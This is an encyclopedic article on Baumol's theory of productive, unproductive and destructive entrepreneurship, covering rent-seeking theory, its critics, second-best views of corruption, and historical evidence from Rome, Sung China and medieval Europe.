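# Productive and unproductive entrepreneurship: how payoffs divide effort between production and working the rules

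## Rents, rules and the gap between private and social return

In economics, productive and unproductive entrepreneurship are two ways enterprising people enrich themselves. Productive enterprise adds to what a society produces, as when someone designs a cheaper pump or brings a crop to a region where nobody had grown it. Unproductive enterprise moves existing wealth from one holder to another, as when a lawyer finds a loophole that diverts a subsidy to her client. Destructive enterprise, such as armed raiding, reduces total wealth. The economist William Baumol (1990) drew the distinction in *Entrepreneurship*. He used "entrepreneur" as a neutral term for anyone, whether inventor or lobbyist, who is ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power or prestige by whatever means.

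This builds on two older lines of work, one on the profit people make by doing something new and the other on the income people get from a privilege.

### Profit from new combinations

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known account of entrepreneurial profit in 1912. In a settled trade, competition pushes prices down towards costs, and nobody earns much beyond ordinary wages and interest. A person who does something new escapes this for a while. A mill owner whose loom halves the cost of cloth can go on selling at roughly the old price, and he keeps the difference until his rivals copy the loom. Schumpeter called such departures "new combinations", and he listed five kinds:

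1. introducing a new good, or a new quality of an existing one;
2. introducing a new method of production, which need not rest on any scientific discovery;
3. opening a new market;
4. securing a new source of raw materials or half-finished goods;
5. reorganising an industry, for example by creating a monopoly or by breaking one up.

The fifth item fits poorly with the rest because it includes creating a monopoly as well as breaking one up. Breaking up a monopoly makes goods cheaper, but someone who buys every salt works in the country and then raises the price of salt has also carried out a new combination. His profit is just as real, but it comes at his customers' expense, so a large profit alone is not evidence that anyone has produced anything. Baumol cited this item when he proposed extending the list to include innovations such as a new legal gambit that diverts money to whoever exploits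 it first. He granted that this might look strange in a list of innovations, but Schumpeter had already included the creation of monopolies, which Baumol thought no less questionable.

### Rent, and the cost of chasing it

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. A surgeon who earns 180,000 a year but would stay in surgery for 100,000 receives a rent of 80,000. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a biographical entry, equivalently defines a seller's rent as what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted to produce. Some rents come from natural scarcity, as with a rare skill or good soil. Others exist because a government limits who may sell, for example through an exclusive charter or a fixed number of taxi permits.

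Until the 1960s most economists considered rents of the latter kind more unfair than costly to society. They reasoned roughly as follows. Suppose a trade sells 100 units at a price of 10, which just covers costs. A monopolist takes over and raises the price to 12, and sales fall to 90. The remaining buyers pay 2 more on each of 90 units, which transfers 180 from them to the monopolist. The 10 units that no longer sell were worth, on average, 1 more to their buyers than they cost to make, so another 10 is lost without going to anyone. On the usual diagram the 180 is a rectangle and the 10 is a small triangle, and economists counted only the triangle as a loss to society.

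Economists who measured the deadweight-loss triangles from monopoly and tariffs found very small losses. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States that put the loss from monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. None of the estimates for tariffs in the same collection exceeded 1 per cent. These results were awkward for economists, who had spent decades denouncing both monopoly and tariffs. Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), quoted Robert Mundell's warning that unless someone re-examined the tools behind these studies, someone else would conclude that economics had "ceased to be important".

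Tullock responded by re-examining the rectangle. A firm facing stiff competition might earn close to nothing. If it would make 100 without rivals and could get rid of them by spending 99, it would do so. Its accounts would then show a profit of 1, and a statistician looking for monopoly in the profit figures would find hardly any, although the firm had used up 99 in becoming a monopolist. Tullock was most interested in cases where the firm spends the 99 on winning protection from a government. Three journals rejected the article, and one referee advised him to remove the part about theft.

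Theft shows most clearly how transfers can waste resources. A stolen radio still plays in the thief's house, so the transfer itself does not make society poorer. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, adds a thief who takes three radios and drops one on the way out; the broken radio corresponds to the deadweight-loss triangle. The main loss arises because the chance to steal draws some people into theft and leads others to spend on protection, using time and material they could have put to other uses. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war, since people will invest in getting or stopping a transfer wherever one is likely. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, states the general principle that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture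 them.

How much of the rectangle is wasted depends on the competition for it. Posner assumed that firms keep spending until the last dollar raises the expected value of holding the monopoly by exactly one dollar, and that the cost of becoming a monopolist is constant. On those assumptions, the whole rectangle is lost. He used them to rework an estimate that had put the triangle at 0.1 per cent of American national product, and got a total loss of 3.4 per cent. He did not believe the new number either, because the original study used high profits to identify monopolies, and firms that spend their profits on obtaining monopolies may not show high profits.

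### Import licences in India and Turkey

Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or defend a rent, with no matching addition to output. Tullock described the idea but did not name it. Krueger introduced the term in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), apparently without having seen Tullock's article.

Her main case was the import licence. When a government caps imports, a licence holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price, so the licence is worth money and firms compete for it. How they compete depends on how officials allocate the licences. If officials allocate them in proportion to factory capacity, an owner may have reason to build a second plant while the first stands half idle. If they divide them among all applicants, too many wholesalers enter the trade, each too small to be efficient. If they use their judgement, firms send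 people to the capital, open offices there, hire officials' relatives and pay bribes.

Krueger argues that bribery wastes resources, even though the bribe itself is a transfer from the firm to the official, because people compete for the official's job. If government posts carry large unofficial incomes, more people will spend years on the necessary degrees, or remain unemployed while they wait for an appointment.

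She then built a small model of an economy that grows food and exports some of it in return for consumer goods. Suppose that a farm worker produces food worth 10, that distributing the permitted imports takes 20 people, and that the cap on imports lets distributors collect 500 between them. Each distributor would make 25, so farm workers leave the land to seek licences until the average takings of everyone involved, successful or not, fall to the farm wage. That happens when 50 people share the 500. The extra 30 people distribute nothing, since the cap fixes the quantity of imports, and the farms lose 30 × 10 = 300 of food. The licences are also worth 300, which is the 500 that distributors collect minus the 200 that the labour of 20 people would have earned on the farms. With a constant farm wage and free entry, the value of the rents therefore equals the output lost when people compete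 for licences. A tariff that held imports to the same level would have kept those 30 people in farming.

Krueger's estimates are interesting because of this equality. For India in 1964 she put all rents at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of that. A government committee had reported that licences sold for 100 to 500 per cent of their face value, and she used 75 per cent to be cautious. For Turkey in 1968 she had prices for a sample that covered about a tenth of all imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She added 50 per cent to the 1,443 million for ordinary wholesaling costs and took the remaining 1,404 million of the wholesale price to be the value of the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that was about 15 per cent of Turkey's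 national product.

Krueger measured what the licences were worth, which is an upper bound on the rent-seeking, as Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out, though people often cite these figures as its cost. The post attributes India's 7.3 per cent to Turkey, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Krueger wrote that the rents measure the extra loss only if one believes that people compete for them. Estimates of the loss depend heavily on this assumption. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, equated rents with losses, covered controls on capital, labour and goods markets as well as trade, and arrived at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product.

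The equality probably fails in most cases. Firms' known spending on winning favours is far below what the favours are worth, a gap called the Tullock paradox, which Bartha (2026) discusses in *Political Influence and Corporate Profits*. Rent-seekers who dislike risk will hold back, and so will outsiders who have no realistic chance against a minister's friends. Bartha's study of Hungary's 1,000 largest firms depends on rents surviving the competition for them, because otherwise they would not appear in profits. Between 2008–2012 and 2019–2023, the average return on assets in Hungarian construction rose from 3.3 to 10.1 per cent, and profit shares also jumped in agriculture and finance, while no Czech sector showed a significant rise. Higher profits are only indirect evidence of political favour. But if rents do survive, the waste is smaller than Krueger's equality implies, and the winners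 keep more, which makes rent-seeking a better career for anyone with connections.

### Rules and payoffs

Whether rent-seeking is rewarded at all depends on institutions. Economists use the word for the laws, customs and norms of status that determine what a person gains from each activity, not for organisations. Baumol calls institutions the rules of the game. He counts standing as well as money, since a rule can discourage an activity by making it unprofitable or disgraceful. The payoff structure is the set of relative rewards that institutions create.

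Krueger ends her article with two imaginary extremes. In an economy with no restrictions, a trader who wants a windfall has to adopt a new technology or read the market better than other people do. In an economy with restrictions on everything, the only way to get ahead is through the licensing office, so entrepreneurs spend all their time there. The trader could be the same person in both economies. In *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008), Buchanan argues that people have always sought rents, but that the activity has grown in importance because institutional changes created opportunities that did not exist in the nineteenth century. People can also put effort into changing the rules, but it is simplest to begin with fixed rules.

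The private return on an activity is what the person doing it gains. The social return is the net gain to everyone, including that person. Each of the 30 licence-hunters in the farming example earns a private return of 10 but produces a social return of zero.

The same gap can influence a single choice. An engineer can spend a year either finishing a project or pursuing a lawsuit over who owns the income from an existing patent. The project will earn her 80 and add 150 to output, while the lawsuit will earn her 100 and add nothing.

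| | Project | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| She receives | 80 | 100 |
| Everyone else receives | 70 | −100 |
| Total added to output | 150 | 0 |

If she goes by her own return, she sues. She ends up 20 better off than she would have been with the project, and everyone else ends up 170 worse off, so society loses 150. That loss is the value of the project nobody built, since the 100 she wins in court is only a transfer from the defendant. If the defendant also hires a lawyer who would otherwise have produced 40, the loss rises to 190.

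Useful work commonly benefits people other than the one who does it, and if the lawsuit had paid 70, she would have finished the project despite the gap between 80 and 150. The gap does harm when the option that pays her more is worth less to society, and a modest change of rules can correct that. A court fee of 25 would cut her gain from suing to 75 and send her back to engineering, with her skills and her desire for money unchanged. The example is simplified. Real lawsuits often enforce contracts or deter fraud, so their social return is not zero, and an engineer who loves her work might give up 20 to keep doing it.

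In 1990 Baumol treated the engineer herself, and everyone of similar ingenuity, as a resource that payoffs allocate among uses, much as they allocate capital among industries. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who Baumol says reached the hypothesis independently, built it into a model of economic growth in which the most able people go wherever ability pays best.

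## Baumol's argument that payoffs direct enterprise

Baumol proposed that when a country's growth slows, its enterprising people are still active, but in work that adds less to output. Commentators often say instead that the people have lost their enterprising spirit, a diagnosis Baumol called "a counsel of despair" because nobody knows how to revive such a spirit. If he is right, a government can look for whatever drew enterprising people into less productive work, which is easier to find and change than a nation's temperament.

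Schumpeter never asked how ingenious people divide their efforts among the items on his list of new combinations. Baumol thought this was because little depends on the answer when nearly everything on the list is useful. If clever people turn from improving looms to inventing dyes, the public has no obvious reason to worry. Adding new ways of seeking rents to the list changes this, because a clever person can now move from work that makes other people richer to work that makes them poorer. The broad definition of the entrepreneur is important for the same reason. Baumol had to assume only that some ingenious people do not much care whether the things that enrich them also add to output, not that all of them are selfish.

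### The three propositions

The argument has three parts:

1. The rules that set the relative payoffs to different kinds of enterprise vary dramatically between times and places.
2. The direction of enterprise varies between economies in step with those rules.
3. The division of enterprise between productive and unproductive activities can strongly affect how much an economy innovates and how widely its inventions spread.

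The policy conclusion depends on all three claims. A government can increase innovation by changing the rules only if entrepreneurs respond to the rules and their choice of activity affects everyone else.

Baumol thought his historical cases, from Rome, China and medieval Europe, emphatically confirmed the first proposition and strongly suggested the second without proving it. For the third he could offer only a correlation between what societies rewarded and how vigorously they innovated, because nobody can rerun history with one rule changed. He compared societies centuries apart because rules usually change slowly. Boettke and Piano (2016), in *Baumol's productive and unproductive entrepreneurship after 25 years*, think such comparisons suit the subject and are disappointed that Baumol's paper did not bring narrative evidence back into political economy. Still, these societies differed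 in many ways besides their rules, and a handful of cases is too few to separate the causes.

Baumol had firmer support from research on inventors. The economist Jacob Schmookler and others after him had found strong evidence that inventors direct their effort towards whatever they expect to be profitable. Baumol added that some of these economists went too far by writing as if demand alone determined which inventions occur.

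Baumol's argument holds if the productive contribution of entrepreneurs varies much more than their number does, which is all he claims in his abstract. Suppose one country has 100 enterprising people, of whom 80 work in production, and another has 110, of whom 22 do. The second country has more entrepreneurs but little more than a quarter as many productive ones. Readers sometimes take Baumol to assume that every society has the same number of entrepreneurs, and *Entrepreneurship and Second-best Institutions* (Douhan and Henrekson, 2008) describes him as treating the supply as roughly constant. Some of his wording supports that description, since he wrote that the rules, and not the supply of entrepreneurs, change significantly from one period to another. But in the same paragraph he accepted that new rules can change the number of entrepreneurs.

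### Different people for different rules

Enterprise can also change direction without any entrepreneur switching activities. Baumol pointed out that when the rules begin to favour a different activity, people suited to the old one may stop being entrepreneurs, and people suited to the new one may become entrepreneurs for the first time. He compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece goes where circumstances let it fit. The economist Joan Robinson had used the same image for different kinds of land.

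Suppose Anna is good with machines, Ben is good at argument, and either could earn 60 as a clerk. New rules then halve what pump-building pays and double what lawsuits pay.

| | Building pumps | Bringing lawsuits | Working as a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, old rules | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Anna, new rules | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben, old rules | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Ben, new rules | 15 | 90 | 60 |

Under the old rules, Anna builds pumps and Ben is a clerk. When the rules change, Anna becomes a clerk and Ben starts suing people. The economy still has one entrepreneur, but its enterprise has gone from productive to unproductive, even though no one has switched from building pumps to suing.

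The second proposition is about the direction of enterprise across a whole economy, so a study that followed Anna for years and found that she never sued anyone would not refute it. For the same reason, a national shift from engineering to law does not show that engineers have moved into law, because the country may only have started to pay a different sort of person. The speed of the change may also depend on whether the same people switch or different people take over, since Anna can leave pump-building in a month, but a country with few people like Ben may have to wait years while they train.

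### Why Baumol holds goals fixed

Anna and Ben want to earn more under both sets of rules. Baumol treated real entrepreneurs in much the same way, and described the aims of people in very different eras in the same words. He admitted that it would be "ridiculous" to imply that a Roman senator, a Chinese official of the Sung dynasty and an American industrialist had virtually identical attitudes. He suspected that they had more in common than a casual observer would expect, but his argument did not depend on this. Even if their aims differed greatly, he reasoned, knowing this would be of little use to a policymaker, because governments are notoriously bad at changing what people want and do not have centuries to try. Governments can change a tax or a court rule much faster.

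This is a practical claim about what a government should try to change. It does not imply that motives make no difference to where enterprise goes, because motives can have an effect even if a government cannot change them.

Two hypothetical towns have the same laws and the same number of engineers, all of whom would earn 20 more by suing than by finishing their projects. In the first town, nine in ten engineers would be ashamed to sue or like building things too much to stop. In the second, only one in ten feels this way, so nine times as many engineers sue. Motives explain the whole difference, but a court fee of 25 would still send every engineer in both towns back to work. Changing the rules can therefore be better than trying to change motives, even where motives explain all the variation.

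Baumol also claimed that entrepreneurs' objectives have changed much less over the centuries than the rules have, but he gave little evidence for it. Aims will look constant if they are described as wealth, power and prestige, because those terms are broad enough to cover both a general who wants a triumph and a manufacturer who wants a knighthood.

Baumol's discussion of Japan shows why he preferred to look at the rules first. Observers often attributed Japan's small number of lawyers and lawsuits to a cultural dislike of litigation. Baumol allowed that this might be true, but he also pointed to antitrust law. An American firm that wins an antitrust suit against a rival can collect three times its damages. A Japanese firm needed permission from the Japan Fair Trade Commission to sue, which the commission rarely gave, and the firm could not appeal a refusal. Even people eager to sue would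 bring few such suits under that rule. But the comparison does not show how much of the difference in litigation the rule explains. The two countries may also have differed in attitudes, and a dislike of litigation may be one reason Japan had the rule.

Values also affect whether anyone wants better rules. Baumol set this aside in a footnote, where he assumed a society that already favours productivity growth and asked only which measures would serve it. His advice is therefore for a government already willing to take it. He also thought that historians, sociologists and anthropologists were far from able to explain how rules change.

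### Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong

Baumol reasonably counts prestige among the payoffs, since people plainly turn down money for it. But no career could count against the theory if its defenders can fill in the payoffs after seeing what people chose. Suppose a merchant gives up a profitable business for a badly paid government post. A defender can say that the post carried prestige. If the merchant's brother stays in trade, the defender can say that the money outweighed the prestige for him.

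Baumol anticipated this objection and replied that his discussion was "no tissue of tautologies", because particular changes in the rules yield testable predictions. Firms sometimes bring private antitrust suits to hamper a competitor, and he expected fewer such suits if a firm that sued and lost had to pay both sides' legal costs. He also mentioned a proposal to raise capital gains tax sharply on assets held for a short time and cut it on assets held for, say, two years or more, which should shift takeovers towards the sort that improves productivity. In both cases, anyone can read the change in payoffs in the statute before firms respond.

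This answer works well where the payoffs are money and the rules are laws. If a legislature makes losing plaintiffs pay and the number of hostile suits stays the same, the theory has failed a test, provided its defenders don't then add a new payoff, such as executives' enjoyment of a fight. The answer works less well for standing, because there is no published measure of prestige. A historian can still find evidence of it, for example in laws that bar people in certain trades from public office, or in the marriages that rich families arranged for their children. Such evidence can support an explanation as long as it doesn't come from the career choices the historian wants to explain.

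The tests are also much narrower than the theory. A fall in antitrust suits after a change in legal costs would show that firms respond to legal costs, which few people doubt, but it would be weak evidence that differences in rules explain why one civilisation put its inventions to use and another did not.

Baumol also replied that an extensive search of the literature had turned up no discussion of how entrepreneurs divide their efforts, which suggested to him that the idea was not entirely self-evident. This is weak evidence, because people can overlook an obvious idea as easily as a surprising one. Boettke and Piano remark that the proposition seems so basic once stated that it is amazing nobody had put it that way before, which could be true of either kind of idea.

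Douhan and Henrekson raise a different problem, which they also call a circularity. Payoffs direct effort, but some of that effort goes into changing the payoffs. If a tax code sets a rate of 40 per cent but advisers have sold every large firm a scheme that brings it down to 15, anyone deciding whether to build a large firm will reckon with 15. Douhan and Henrekson therefore separate codified institutions, the rules as written, from effective institutions, the rules as they work in practice. This kind of circularity does not make the theory empty, since two things that affect each other can both be predicted, as an engineer can predict both a thermostat's behaviour and the temperature of the room. But it weakens Baumol's first reply, because a researcher cannot always read the payoffs in a statute and then treat them as fixed.

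### Sorting one kind of enterprise from another

The third proposition also risks being circular. If "productive" means whatever raises output, then productive enterprise raises output by definition. To make the proposition testable, a researcher has to classify activities by kind, for example inventing as productive and suing as unproductive, before looking at what happened to output.

Many activities are hard to sort in this way. Baumol noted that takeovers can discipline inefficient managers, but that a raider can also threaten one to extract "greenmail", a payment from the company to be rid of him. An antitrust suit may be legitimate or may serve only to hamper a rival. He concluded that it would not be easy to discourage the harmful cases without undermining the useful ones. His later definition is broader. *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023)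 quotes a 1993 book in which he called enterprise productive if it contributes "directly or indirectly" to net output or to the capacity to produce more. That definition would include a lawyer who makes contracts reliable and a good night watchman.

The line between unproductive and destructive enterprise is also unclear. Padilla (2016), in *Guest editorial*, points out that Baumol said little about destructive enterprise despite putting it in his title. Many readers take "unproductive" to mean a pure transfer that leaves output unchanged. Douhan and Henrekson object that hardly anything fits this description, because entrepreneurial talent is scarce and a person who uses it on a transfer, like the engineer who sues, could have produced something instead. They therefore merge the two types into "non-productive" enterprise, and Minniti and colleagues report that McCaffrey has proposed much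 the same merger on the same grounds. March, Martin and Redford (2016), in *The substance of entrepreneurship and the entrepreneurship of substances*, instead add superfluous, erroneous and protective enterprise to Baumol's three types, and illustrate all six with cases from legal and illegal drug markets.

Merging unproductive and destructive entrepreneurship hides a difference between them. A lawsuit that wastes a year of an engineer's time deprives society of what the engineer would have produced, while a raid that burns a village destroys wealth that already existed. In *A Model of Destructive Entrepreneurship*, Sameeksha Desai and her co-authors keep destructive entrepreneurship as a separate category and define it by the destruction of wealth. Unproductive entrepreneurship can also lead to the destructive kind. Minniti and colleagues give the example of American banks, whose influence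 over their regulators helped loosen lending rules and whose lending then helped bring down the housing market.

### Bribes that get round bad rules

In 1964 the economist Nathaniel Leff argued that bribery, which looks like a plain case of unproductive enterprise, can help an economy when government policy is bad. Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, quotes him as saying that if the government has erred, "the course made possible by corruption may well be the better one". Leff's example, recounted in Hear This Idea's *Toke Aidt on Corruption and Political Economy*, was a price freeze in Chile and Brazil. Chile's fairly honest officials enforced the freeze and production stagnated, while a fairly corrupt agency in Brazil sabotaged it.

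Economists call this a second-best argument. If one distortion is already in place and nobody can remove it, adding another may improve matters. Suppose a baker must wait twelve months for a permit that protects no one, and her bakery would add 10 a month to output. She pays an official 30 and gets the permit in two months. The payment transfers 30 from her to him, but the bakery opens ten months early, which adds 100 to output.

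Bardhan sets out two more such arguments. If firms compete in bribes for a government contract, the firm with the lowest costs can afford the largest bribe, so the contract may go to the most efficient firm. And if people can pay to move up a queue, those who lose most by waiting will pay most, which can reduce the total cost of waiting. Both arguments can fail. A firm can also afford a large bribe because it plans to supply poor goods at the price of good ones. And because no court will enforce a bribe, the official may take the baker's 30 and then ask for more.

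A more serious difficulty is that the official may have caused the twelve-month delay himself. Leff takes the bad rule as given, but Bardhan replies that bad rules and bribery are often parts of the same political system. Gunnar Myrdal, citing an Indian government committee of 1964, had argued that corrupt officials may slow down paperwork to attract bribes. If an honest office would have issued the permit in two months, the baker's bribe has only removed the delay the official added, and it gives him a reason to delay the next applicant.

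Douhan and Henrekson extend the second-best argument from bribery to enterprise in general. They say that Baumol implicitly judged activities against ideal institutions, under which any time spent chasing a licence is wasted. Under the institutions a business owner actually faces, that time may be what allows the factory to open. They cite studies in which inefficient institutions did less harm where corruption was high, and another in which corruption softened the effect of such institutions on the entry of new firms. They also mention research on the Sicilian Mafia, which thrived after a reform moved land into private hands without creating public bodies to enforce the law. All this evidence is about how much damage bad institutions do once they exist, so it does not answer Myrdal's worry about what keeps them bad.

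Douhan and Henrekson then propose dividing enterprise differently. A business entrepreneur profits from an innovation in production, and an institutional entrepreneur profits by changing how a rule works. They describe four ways to sell such a change to a client.

| | A rule that helps the client | A rule that burdens the client |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a change | Making the rule work better, as the Mafia does when it protects property that the state leaves unguarded | Weakening the rule's effect, as a tax adviser does |
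| Selling the withdrawal of a threat | Agreeing not to weaken the rule, as an official does who could cancel the client's monopoly licence | Agreeing not to invoke the rule, as a litigant does with a law that the state seldom enforces |

A rule that helps the client may harm everyone else, and the monopoly licence probably does. The scheme therefore sorts activities by what the entrepreneur does and leaves their effect on output for later study, so nobody has to call an activity wasteful before examining it. But a government can no longer use the scheme alone to decide which activities to discourage, which was the main use of Baumol's distinction.

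### Productive relative to what?

Lucas and Fuller (2017), in *Productive, unproductive, and destructive—Relative to what?*, argue that the social value of an activity depends on the entrepreneur's next best alternative, and that institutions limit those alternatives. Society is better off when people work around bad institutions than when they attempt less. But an apparently productive business may create no social value, for instance because its founder would otherwise have done something more useful. Padilla describes a case he studied with Nicolás Cachanosky, in which entrepreneurs stored mobile phones outside New York City's high schools. The two researchers call such work indirectly productive because it eases a burden that regulation created.

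A hypothetical fixer steers bakers' applications through slow permit offices. His work lets bakeries open early and adds 60 a year to output. If he gave it up, those bakeries would stay shut, and he would drive a lorry and add 40. If the country abolished the permits, the bakeries would open without him, and he could run a workshop that adds 90.

| Comparison | Output with the fixer at work | Output in the alternative | Difference |
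|---|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 60 | 0 | +60 |
| He drives a lorry under the same rules | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| The country abolishes permits | 60 | 150 | −90 |

All three figures are correct. The last is a judgement on the permits, since he cannot abolish them by changing jobs. Douhan and Henrekson observe that Baumol wanted to evaluate whole sets of institutions, not individual activities. On this reading, Baumol is concerned with the −90 and Lucas and Fuller with the +20, so they do not contradict each other.

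The best way to classify a single activity is probably by its marginal effect on output. This is how much total output would change if the person did a little less of the activity and switched to their next best alternative, while the rules and everyone else's conduct stayed the same. By this test, the engineer's lawsuit is not productive, but the fixer is, and so is the baker's bribe if she would otherwise have waited the full twelve months.

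The test is hard to apply, because nobody observes what the person would otherwise have done. It also counts only output, although some rules exist to protect other things. A factory owner who bribes an inspector to ignore a limit on lead may well raise measured output. Minniti and colleagues mention Elert and Henrekson's suggestion that the social effect of evading a regulation depends on the intentions behind it, but one cannot tell from output which intentions deserve respect.

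Holding the rules fixed also leaves out the effect that worried Myrdal. One fixer changes almost nothing, but ten thousand who share their fees with officials may be the reason no official wants to simplify the permits. Each fixer adds 20 at the margin, but together they keep in place a system that costs the country 90 per fixer. Adding up the marginal effects would therefore show a gain where the country has a loss. Comparing whole societies, as Baumol does, can reveal that loss because it can contrast a country that has such a system with one that doesn't.

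## Historical evidence from Rome, China and Europe

Baumol illustrated his argument with societies from ancient Rome to eighteenth-century England. He chose the periods economic historians most often study to learn how inventions spread. He therefore knew each society's reputation for innovation before he described its rules, which makes a match between the two easier to find. He relied entirely on historians' accounts, warned that specialists disputed many of them, and said he was not contributing to economic history. Historians have since revised some of those accounts, and economists have studied two later changes of rules with much better data.

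### Rome and the water mill

Romans of high rank wanted wealth, but only some ways of getting it were respectable. A senator could live off land, lend money at interest, or take a share of the proceeds of conquest and provincial government. Cicero governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, in 51 and 50 BC. He was an honest governor, yet he left with a legitimate profit of 2.2 million sesterces. He once said that 600,000 a year would pay for a life of luxury. Trade and manufacturing could also make a man rich, but they lowered his standing, and much of both was run by freedmen, former slaves who bore a stigma for life. Successful freedmen tended to retire to the country and put their money into land and loans, as the upper classes did.

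Baumol thought these payoffs helped to explain why Rome made so little of its inventions. Engineers in Alexandria knew almost every kind of gearing in use today and had a working steam engine, but they used the engine only to open and close the doors of a temple. Baumol's main example was the water mill, the first major source of power on land that did not depend on muscle. He relied on Moses Finley, a leading historian of the ancient economy, who wrote that the Romans had the mill in the first century BC, made little use of it before the third century AD, and did not adopt it generally until the fifth or sixth. Some historians blamed slavery for the delay. Baumol replied that slaves cost money to feed, so an owner who wanted to be rich would have replaced them with a mill if it was cheaper.

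There was probably no such delay. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson, in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, describes how Örjan Wikander overturned the old chronology in 1984, six years before Baumol's article. Early medieval documents mention water mills far more often than Roman ones do, mainly because they are different kinds of document. Epic poets, tragedians and philosophers had little reason to write about mills, whereas law codes, saints' lives and monastic charters often mention them. Most of the mills excavated by 1984 came from the second and third centuries AD, yet no surviving literary text from that period mentions a water mill.

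Archaeologists have since tripled the number of known sites, and the peak in those two centuries has become more pronounced. Wilson concluded that this is probably not because the Romans built in stone and their mills survived better, since many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden and shifting rivers have had longer to wash the older sites away. Wilson (2002), in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*, argues that water power was already widely used by the first century AD, in mining as well as in milling. Munro (2002), in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries*, still dated widespread use of the mill to the fourth or fifth century. Excavated sites are better evidence for the date than texts, because they don't depend on what Roman authors chose to write about. However, they show only when mills were more or less common, not what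 share of Roman grain was milled in them.

Anecdotes about Roman inventors are less useful. Finley retold a story in which a man shows the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward, and Tiberius has him beheaded so that gold will not lose its value. But Wilson quotes the Roman biographer Suetonius on the later emperor Vespasian, who paid an engineer well for a cheap way of hauling columns but declined to use it, to keep labourers in work.

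The archaeological evidence does not contradict Baumol's account of the rules, and senators may have looked down on trade as much as he thought. But it largely undermines his claim of stagnation, which those rules were supposed to explain, at least for the mill. A defender could answer that a landowner who built a mill was improving his estate, which was respectable, so the rules never discouraged milling. That may be true, and Baumol himself mentioned historians who thought the Roman interest in better farming had been underrated. But this explanation was devised after the result was known, and it would explain away almost any Roman innovation that happened near a farm. Rome still shows that the rules of different societies attach honour to different activities, but it is now poor evidence that such rules hold back innovation.

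### Examinations under the Sung

In China under the Sung dynasty (960 to the 1270s), the greatest rewards went to men who passed the imperial examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. The examinations took place every three years, and only several hundred candidates in the whole country passed each time. Those who passed could expect high office and a social standing that no merchant could reach, however rich.

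Officials also made money from their posts, though not mainly from their salaries, which were low. The historian Étienne Balazs described officials who borrowed to get a post and then recovered the debt, with interest, from the people they governed. Merchants had less security. An emperor short of funds could confiscate a rich subject's property, so people with money had a reason to avoid visible investments such as workshops. Many merchants bought land instead and prepared their sons for the examinations.

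The Chinese had invented paper, gunpowder, elaborate water clocks and perhaps the compass, and commerce seems to have prospered under the Sung, but according to some historians industry never flourished. Baumol suggested that the rewards of government office had drawn ingenious people away from industry.

The timing counts against this. The state created the examinations in 605, used them on a small scale under the Tang dynasty and expanded them under the Sung, as Bai recounts in a working-paper version of *Farewell to Confucianism* (2019). China therefore prospered under the Sung while the payoff to studying for office was spreading. Some of Baumol's evidence on the rules also dates from after the Sung fell. He was confident that officials deliberately obstructed private business from the fourteenth century onwards, but said only that some historians thought the obstruction began much earlier.

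China's later record also complicates the claim that the examinations held back its economy. Bai cites work by economic historians, including Angus Maddison and Kenneth Pomeranz, for the view that China was an economic leader in the fourteenth century and even in the eighteenth. By then the examinations had been the main route into government for most of the preceding several centuries. A country can evidently stay rich by the standards of its time while many of its ablest men spend their youth learning to write Confucian essays. China might have been richer still without the examinations, but a comparison with Europe cannot establish that. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the examinations may have done most of their damage in the nineteenth century, when there was foreign machinery to copy but the people best able to learn about it were studying Confucian texts.

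### Barons, monks and mercenaries

In early medieval Europe, land and castles were the most valuable things a man could own, and a common way to get more was to take them from somebody else. Barons in Normandy repeatedly attacked one another's estates, and the hope of land was a prime reason William the Conqueror's followers joined his invasion of England. English custom gave a father's whole estate to his eldest son, so a younger son who did not want to enter the Church often had no respectable way to make a fortune except war. William Marshal, the fourth son of a minor noble, became one of the richest men in England by fighting.

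Baumol accepted that many barons enjoyed fighting for its own sake, and claimed only that it also paid. The barons adopted the stirrup, rebuilt wooden castles in stone, and replaced square towers with round ones because attackers could bring down a square tower by digging under its corners. Such inventiveness in warfare is a clear example of destructive enterprise, and it fits the idea that payoffs determine what ingenious people work on.

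Baumol's account of medieval warfare fits the record of economic growth less well. He connected this kind of warfare with slow growth between Charlemagne's death in 814 and the end of the tenth century. But William the Conqueror invaded England in 1066, and William Marshal served the kings of the late twelfth century, when water mills were already common in France and southern England. The raiders Baumol describes in most detail therefore lived in what he regarded as a productive age. Either the rules changed more gradually than his division into periods implies, or an economy can innovate quickly while many of its ambitious men still turn to warfare.

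The rules did improve. By the end of the eleventh century towns had won protection from arbitrary taxation and confiscation, and a serf who ran away to a town became free after a year and a day. The Church, and later stronger governments, restrained private war. Over the next two centuries builders adapted the water mill to crush olives, saw timber, hammer metal, clean woollen cloth and work the bellows of furnaces. At the start of the fourteenth century 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. The remaining contrast with Rome is probably this variety of uses. Even if the Romans ground grain by water power on a large scale, Baumol's sources credit medieval builders with using it for many more industrial tasks.

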